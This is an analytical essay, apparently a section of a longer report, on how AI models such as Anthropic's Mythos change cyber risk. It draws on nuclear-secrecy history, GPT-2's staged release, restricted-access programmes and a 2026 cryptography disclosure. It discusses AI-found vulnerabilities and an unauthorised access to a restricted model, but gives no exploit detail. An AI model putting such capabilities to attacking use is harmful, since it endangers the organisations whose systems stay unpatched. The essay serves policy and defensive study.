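Hatz found that much of this work does not need AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, for instance, borrow from mutual assured destruction to propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries do not seek dominance through AI because rivals could attack the computing equipment it depends on. Others take warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests that countries will refuse any agreement that locks in a rival's lead. Toby Ord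 concludes from Soviet spying that an AI project could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end. The analogy also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

The analogy is weakest when people copy a nuclear institution directly. Many authors have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most analyses stress that software is harder to inspect than uranium, that private companies lead the work, and that governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Controlling advanced chips as states control uranium looks more promising. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

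Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of using the analogy as a source of policy ideas, but not of using it to forecast when harm will come. Such a forecast requires the causes of delay to be similar. For the bomb, the main causes were the separation of uranium and the hesitation of governments, and neither prevents someone from downloading a model. There is also only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it to find out which parts were luck.

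Other writers base the contrast on speed and visibility. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst possible consequences, but thinks it will spread much more easily. An essay on superintelligence for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet bomb from radioactive dust collected by paper filters on weather aircraft, and how some officials even then refused to believe it. According to the essay, AI will probably have no equivalent of those filters. The same problem applies to finding software flaws, since a government or gang with a capable model can use it without outsiders noticing.

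Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for AI and suggest nuclear power instead. They were writing about accidents with otherwise harmless systems. They set aside military AI and say that attacks on foreign countries are outside that part of their argument, so the passage doesn't count against Krishnan.

Buchanan's view of hacking provides a better objection to Krishnan, whose main point about the bomb is that it let states coerce one another without first winning a war. A state can show others a nuclear weapon without losing it, but if it shows them a software flaw, the maker will fix it. Buchanan has long argued that hacking suits quiet theft and preparation better than threats, and he doesn't think Mythos changes that.

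### Earlier scares and existing capabilities

Ottenheimer compares the coverage of Mythos Preview to a panic in 1983. That year, Milwaukee teenagers called the 414s used a modem to break into computers at the Los Alamos laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. The film *WarGames* had just shown a boy nearly starting a nuclear war in this way. Congress held hearings, and the only legal consequences Ottenheimer reports are two years' probation and a $500 fine.

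The teenagers did little harm mainly because they did not intend much, but they had entered a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the people who worried about its security had a point. Ottenheimer also notes that nearly everyone NBC News quoted about Mythos sold security services. That is a good reason to check their claims, but not evidence that they were wrong.

His comparison with firearms supports his case less well. He writes that repeating and automatic rifles changed tactics without ending war, and that AI will likewise change hacking without ending it. But the alarm argument is about harm, not about whether hacking ends, and automatic weapons killed a great many soldiers before armies adapted.

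Two other precedents show that a technology can turn out well in the end and still do harm first. Anthropic recalls that when fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would find flaws faster, "and they did", though fuzzers are now an important part of defence. TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* describes the exploit kits that criminals later rented out. Blackhole cost very little, and Angler attacked web browsers on an industrial scale. TrustedSec tells this story to calm people down, and the industry did survive, but the abuse of Java applets, small programs that ran inside web pages, continued until software makers changed how browsers treated them. The first premise of the calm argument therefore understates past harm, because only some of the fears came to nothing.

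The second premise is true of the strongest attackers. Lewis divides attackers into leading cyber powers, advanced criminals and everyone else. He thinks the leading powers have probably had something like Mythos for years, at greater cost, but he offers no direct evidence for this, and it would be hard to get. Advanced criminals already succeed so often that he expects the additional losses they cause to be small. The attackers in the third group gain the most.

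Krishnan is worried about that last group, so Lewis's argument supports Krishnan's concern more than it rebuts it. The strongest attackers have reasons for restraint that newcomers may not share. Lewis also warns that states will probably use new flaws to plant hidden programs for later use. If they do, "we may not immediately appreciate the full risk", and a year without visible attacks would be weak evidence of safety.

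### What limits attackers

TrustedSec's main point is that attackers keep getting paid by using entry points that defenders left open months ago. Mandiant's finding that most successful break-ins come from ordinary failures supports this, and so does the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which the gang used a stolen password. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them.

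However, attackers may have used stolen passwords because new flaws took so much work to find. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the search for flaws has always been short of labour. There is so much software that attackers and defenders have each examined only scattered parts of it, and serious flaws remain plentiful. If finding flaws becomes easy enough, attackers will probably use more of them, including against targets that were not worth the effort before.

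Lewis makes nearly the same argument. Criminals choose victims who are easy to break into and likely to pay, so they have favoured healthcare. As attacks become cheaper, other targets become worthwhile, and he worries most about banks, which are better protected than most. The third premise describes how attackers behaved when flaws were expensive to find, and it may not hold for long now that finding them is cheap.

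### The same tools in different hands

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers discover them. They conclude that making models useless for finding flaws would backfire, because determined enemies would train their own. This part of their essay has held up since it was published.

The difficulty comes after flaws are found. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week, and hurried patches may have caused them. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) found that companies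 were changing their methods quickly but very unevenly.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that organisations take up new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If caution slows the spread of AI, that is a reason for alarm, because it will slow defenders more than attackers. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to be careful with AI, and regulators often require it, while criminal gangs have no regulator and usually lose little when an attack fails.

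Attackers have habits and organisations too, so they may not move as fast as they could. But even if society as a whole changes gradually, the slowest defenders could still have a bad few years. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, predicts that defence will eventually win, after perhaps "a few years of constant hacks".

Both sides can cite an incident from October 2026. Several researchers working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many of the world's websites. An attacker could use the flaw to take over the computer behind any unpatched site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researchers planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the fix got out more than six hours early. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth,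 2026) describes a rush to install it while attempted attacks surged.

Defenders had found the flaw first, and the disaster in the headline did not happen, which is a reason for calm. But Dan Lorenc, who released fixed versions early, wrote that his team had first heard only that something was coming in PHP. They found the flaw themselves the same night. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, a plan that depends on many people keeping a secret for days will sometimes fail, and next time the first outsiders to hear may be criminals.

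### Does a failed warning discredit the next one?

AI companies have held back models as too dangerous before, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, and the feared wave of harm did not follow. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, a post on computer scientist Cal Newport's website, concludes that people should almost entirely discount what the companies say until someone can verify it independently.

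That was reasonable in April. The post also suggested, on the basis of early outside tests, that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute and others have since found a large improvement, so a lack of independent checks is no longer a reason to doubt it.

Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings with an example on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor warns against 250 mg and then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes it anyway, is fine, and trusts the doctor less. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that the earlier warnings were not failed predictions, because the doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

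He is right about that, but the safe doses are still some evidence of safety. Suppose a technology has an even chance of causing a disaster in the next ten years, with each year equally likely, and an even chance of never causing one. These invented numbers illustrate how a reasonable person's view would change as years pass without a disaster.

| Quiet years so far | Chance that the disaster will ever come | Chance that it comes next year |
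|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

The sceptic is right to become more confident with each quiet year that nothing will happen, but the danger in the coming year still goes up because the remaining chance is concentrated in fewer years. In this example, it would be a mistake to relax in year nine just because years one to eight were quiet. This result depends on having a time limit. Someone who warns that the disaster could come in any year, without limit, can never be proved wrong, and other people would be justified in paying less and less attention.

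How much a failure counts therefore depends on the content of the warning. The Michelangelo forecast was for a specific day and was wrong. The officials who expected mass-casualty terrorism within five or ten years of the Tokyo attack were also wrong, at least about the date. Those failures should make people less trusting of the same forecasters and anyone who reasons the same way. The critics of SATAN assumed that a free tool would turn large numbers of unskilled people into successful intruders. Some warnings about AI rest on the same assumption, so SATAN's quiet release counts slightly against them, though hardly at all against warnings about unknown flaws.

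Some of the current warnings can also be proved wrong. The 18 months in Krishnan's warning end in October 2027. Mowshowitz reports that many people at a small conference in October 2026 expected the internet to become "a severely hostile place" within six to twelve months, and that some recommended preparing for interruptions to power and water. If the internet is working about as well as usual in late 2027, they will have been wrong, and they should say so before they predict another date.

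## Holding back results and access to gain time

People who discover something dangerous can try to delay the first harm by keeping quiet about the discovery or by choosing who may use it. Nuclear physicists tried silence in 1939. AI companies have mostly tried restricting access, though two of them also tried silence in December 2026. Both methods also keep the discovery from people who would put it to good use, and they may gain very little time if somebody else is about to find the same thing.

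### Szilard's appeal, 1939

In 1935, before fission was discovered, Leo Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). The leading British physicists did think it premature, and they found the idea of secret science alien.

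After the discovery of fission, Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

Nobody yet knew whether a uranium atom releases enough neutrons when it splits to keep a chain reaction going. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was well placed to find out, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

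On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a practical scheme to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a Washington group also studying neutrons promised to cooperate.

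The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's neutrons. This was a misunderstanding, since those stray neutrons came out seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back that they were harmless, but Joliot decided to publish anyway. He believed in open science, and he feared losing the money he needed for nuclear power research if others published first. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting.

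On 22 April Joliot's French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Three German scientists wrote to their government about the possibilities, and the physicist George Thomson warned the British government. Joliot's paper therefore helped to start the German programme that Szilard feared, but it also helped to start the British one. Without the British programme, the United States would probably not have had a bomb before the war ended, so stopping publication might also have delayed the bombing of Hiroshima.

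### American censorship, 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. The US government's uranium committee let the physicists decide whether to withhold their results. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and kept asking others to do the same.

Szilard's most important success was keeping a measurement of carbon secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and in early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured that carbon absorbs hardly any. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied. German scientists did their own experiments, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water,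 which they never had enough of. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, includes Fermi in the small group behind the early efforts to restrict publication and get government support, which overstates his support for secrecy.

Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but the German army gave up on a large programme in December 1941 because it saw no prospect of a weapon in time, and a better reactor might not have changed its mind. Published results can also go unnoticed. Ord notes that Soviet scientists published work on how carbon and heavy water slow neutrons, but that the countries that needed it seem to have missed it.

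In June 1940, a paper from Berkeley reported the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. The Soviets found the paper only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a proper system. He wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would approve the harmless ones for publication and show the rest to a limited number of researchers. Authors would get credit later, when the journals printed the papers with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. He more or less kept his promise about credit. APS News (2024) describes how the *Physical Review*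 came to print many of the wartime papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

Szilard had proposed nearly the same plan a year before Breit did. But by June 1940 German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed only American editors to agree, because the other countries closest to a bomb had already stopped publishing.

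### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had discovered with a colleague in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it. In 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army when he got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one. The army released him for nuclear research the following year. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's head, recalled that the lack of any American response to Flerov's own discovery had been another clue. (JF Ptak Science Books reproduces the remark.)

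Stalin's government had better evidence than the missing articles, because Soviet spies had supplied a summary of Britain's MAUD report in September 1941. But the Soviets did not always trust their spies, and Flerov had reached the same conclusion without seeing any secret papers.

Removing a secret after publication can also draw attention to it. In August 1945 the first release of Smyth's account contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to keep this secret, so they cut the sentence from the second release. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and noticed the deletion, as an attacker might compare two versions of Ferry to find the patch.

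### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text with several fairly plausible paragraphs. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and held back the full version with 1.5 billion. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November.

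OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of any. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but this established only the plausibility of misuse, in Goldstein and Sastry's terms. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By then the delay had lost some of its effect, because two young researchers from Brown University had released their own copy of the full-sized model in August. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

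Sceptics cite GPT-2 as a false alarm that also brought OpenAI a lot of publicity. Supporters of caution reply that the company had warned only of a possibility, and that little was lost by waiting nine months to check. Both points are fair, but the delay doesn't explain the lack of harm, because anyone could download the full model after November 2019 and the feared wave of misuse still did not come. The model was too weak to be of much use to propagandists, since its longer texts tended to wander off the subject. People later used stronger models for most of the purposes OpenAI had listed, so the company was roughly right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about which model would make them worthwhile.

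### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave a few organisations the full version of Mythos Preview, rather than giving everyone a weaker model as OpenAI had done. The eleven launch partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, were the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the open-source group the Linux Foundation, and Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. They and the other participants could use the model to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far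 as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners, then nobody, then some American organisations |
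| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who pass checks for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations in security and the life sciences |

The June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare organisations, which had been scarce in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the US government then used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

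In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, describes the three levels of access. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as monitoring networks and analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing. Glasswing's members moved to the third level, Specialized Access. Users at higher levels face fewer restrictions on what the model will do but stricter checks on their identity and security, and all must let Anthropic retain their data.

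By November Anthropic was holding back much less than it had in April. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with safeguards against dangerous work in computer security and biology. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic now relies mainly on those safeguards. In June it had said that its own safeguards were not strong enough to release such a model to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer's were either.

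Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, but repairs were much slower. On 8 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It offered open-source projects free scans and sent engineers to help the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

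### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that these weaknesses prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency three days earlier. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

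The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a small patch cannot repair them and users have to switch to other algorithms. The American standards agency NIST has already approved "post-quantum" alternatives, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

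Secrecy harms defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw. A bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing how to break it, whereas Ferry's programmers need to know what is wrong before they can write a patch. But the bank has to take the companies' word that the change is urgent, and it can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, if the weaknesses affect how the sender encrypted them.

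Rivals learned from the announcement that AI models can find such weaknesses and that two companies did so separately. This makes the search look worthwhile, much as Hiroshima removed the doubt about whether a bomb would work. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. But the companies could hardly have persuaded the world to replace its cryptography without saying why.

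### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains the purpose of such a delay. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, agrees that terrorists and criminals may soon be able to do great damage with AI, but she doesn't think governments must therefore indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

Her reason is that matching an older model costs less over time, which would leave governments with more and more developers to watch. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with large enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

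She therefore proposes treating the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can make the buffer end later by delaying wide release, and forecasters can make it start earlier by recognising a danger sooner. About seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of comparable open-weight models. Defenders had about 15 months counting from August 2025, when DARPA's contest had shown that AI systems could find and patch real flaws. Starting then would have gained them more time than Glasswing did, although nobody in 2025 could have said how good the models would be by the following spring.

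The time is worth only what defenders do with it. In the earlier model of two searchers, defenders found a given flaw at a rate of 0.3 per year without AI and 3 per year with it. Suppose that attackers get the AI model seven months after defenders do, and that users take two months to install a patch. Defenders must then find the flaw within five months, and the chance that they do is

1 − exp(−3 × 5/12) = 71 per cent.

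The table compares this with defenders who don't use the AI model, and with defenders who use it but take six months for each patch instead of two. It leaves out attackers who find flaws without AI.

| What defenders do | Flaws closed after 7 months | Flaws closed after 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Search at the old rate, with two months for each patch | 12% | 24% |
| Search ten times faster, with two months for each patch | 71% | 94% |
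| Search ten times faster, with six months for each patch | 22% | 83% |

Six more months help defenders little if they keep working as before. The extra time helps most when people are finding flaws quickly but repairing them slowly, which was roughly the state of open-source software in 2026. Faster repairs would help almost as much as the extra six months, and no one would have to hold back a model.

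People can also use the time for more than finding and fixing flaws. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and governments can intervene in the first two stages by restricting the technology. The paper calls intervention in the later stages adaptation. *Avoidance* makes a dangerous use harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers. *Defence* makes the attempt fail, and includes patching. *Remedy* limits the damage when the attempt succeeds, for example with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting a power grid.

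Glasswing consists almost entirely of defence. Remedies deserve more attention than they get, because a hospital that can run on paper for a week is better protected against any flaw, including those in machines nobody can patch. But adaptation can be slow even when people agree on the danger. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

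Toner acknowledges that buffers may not be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and she says she would be pessimistic if several dangers arrived at once.

### Objections to restricted access

Most defenders never received the model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, written about a month after the launch, mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good security and often run old systems that have no patches. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations by then. Defenders without access can still benefit when vendors fix products that update themselves, which is the usual reply to this concern. A hospital running Windows, for example, benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but this doesn't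 help with a scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

People also object that a private company, Anthropic, chose whom to protect. The launch partners were nearly all large American firms, and European governments asked why a private company was making decisions that affected their national security. But somebody had to choose, and Anthropic knew the model best. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over. Government control has not obviously been fairer so far. Just Security reports that the Trump administration resisted adding another 70 organisations in the spring, and the June restrictions shut out foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers.

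This worry is sharper in the cryptography case because the US government includes the NSA, which reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft. This time the agency has publicly urged a faster switch. But the companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long American intelligence knew about the weaknesses before everyone else did, or whether it used them.

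Another objection to secrecy, illustrated by Flerov's letter, is that it shows rivals where to look. This did limited damage in the case of the bomb, because the Soviets still needed stolen designs, uranium and years of factory building. A hint is much more useful in software. The team that heard only that something was coming in PHP found the flaw the same night. The December announcement is vaguer, and it concerns mathematics that experts have studied for decades, but outsiders cannot know how hard the weaknesses are to find with a good enough model.

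Restricting access does not stop rivals from catching up, and the restrictions can be breached. By May 2026 at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, but it ran a restricted programme of its own, Trusted Access for Cyber, so the delay lasted until the open-weight models from China arrived. Toner would accept all of this, since a buffer is temporary by definition. It is a stronger objection to the view that restricted access will keep such models from criminals for good.

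### When delay has worked

Biologists voluntarily paused some of their research in 1974. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they would create a dangerous germ. A committee under the biochemist Paul Berg, who had already halted one of his own experiments, asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain kinds of work. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that colleagues complied, although many disagreed. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, scientists agreed on safety rules that let most of the research resume. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of it, made the rules a condition of its grants. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks but had been right to be careful when they had no data.

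Like Breit's censorship, this pause depended on a small community in which nearly everyone cooperated. Breit could reach American physicists through a handful of editors, and the biologists shared a major source of funds. Both efforts also asked little of scientists, since Breit promised authors their credit and the biologists had to wait only until a conference could settle the rules. Szilard had almost as much support in 1939, but his effort failed because one group in Paris would not cooperate. AI developers now resemble the physicists of 1939 more than those of 1940, because several companies in at least two rival countries can build such models, and some of these companies publish the weights.

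A pause also helps only if people use it to prepare. The biologists used theirs to write safety rules, and software makers usually use the customary 90 days of private warning to produce a patch. Windows users had 59 days to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry, but many didn't. With cryptography, the replacement was ready before the announcement, which is unusually lucky. Even so, two rich companies with excellent engineers don't expect to finish installing it until the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and factories will take longer, and neither company can stop a third laboratory from finding the same weaknesses in the meantime.
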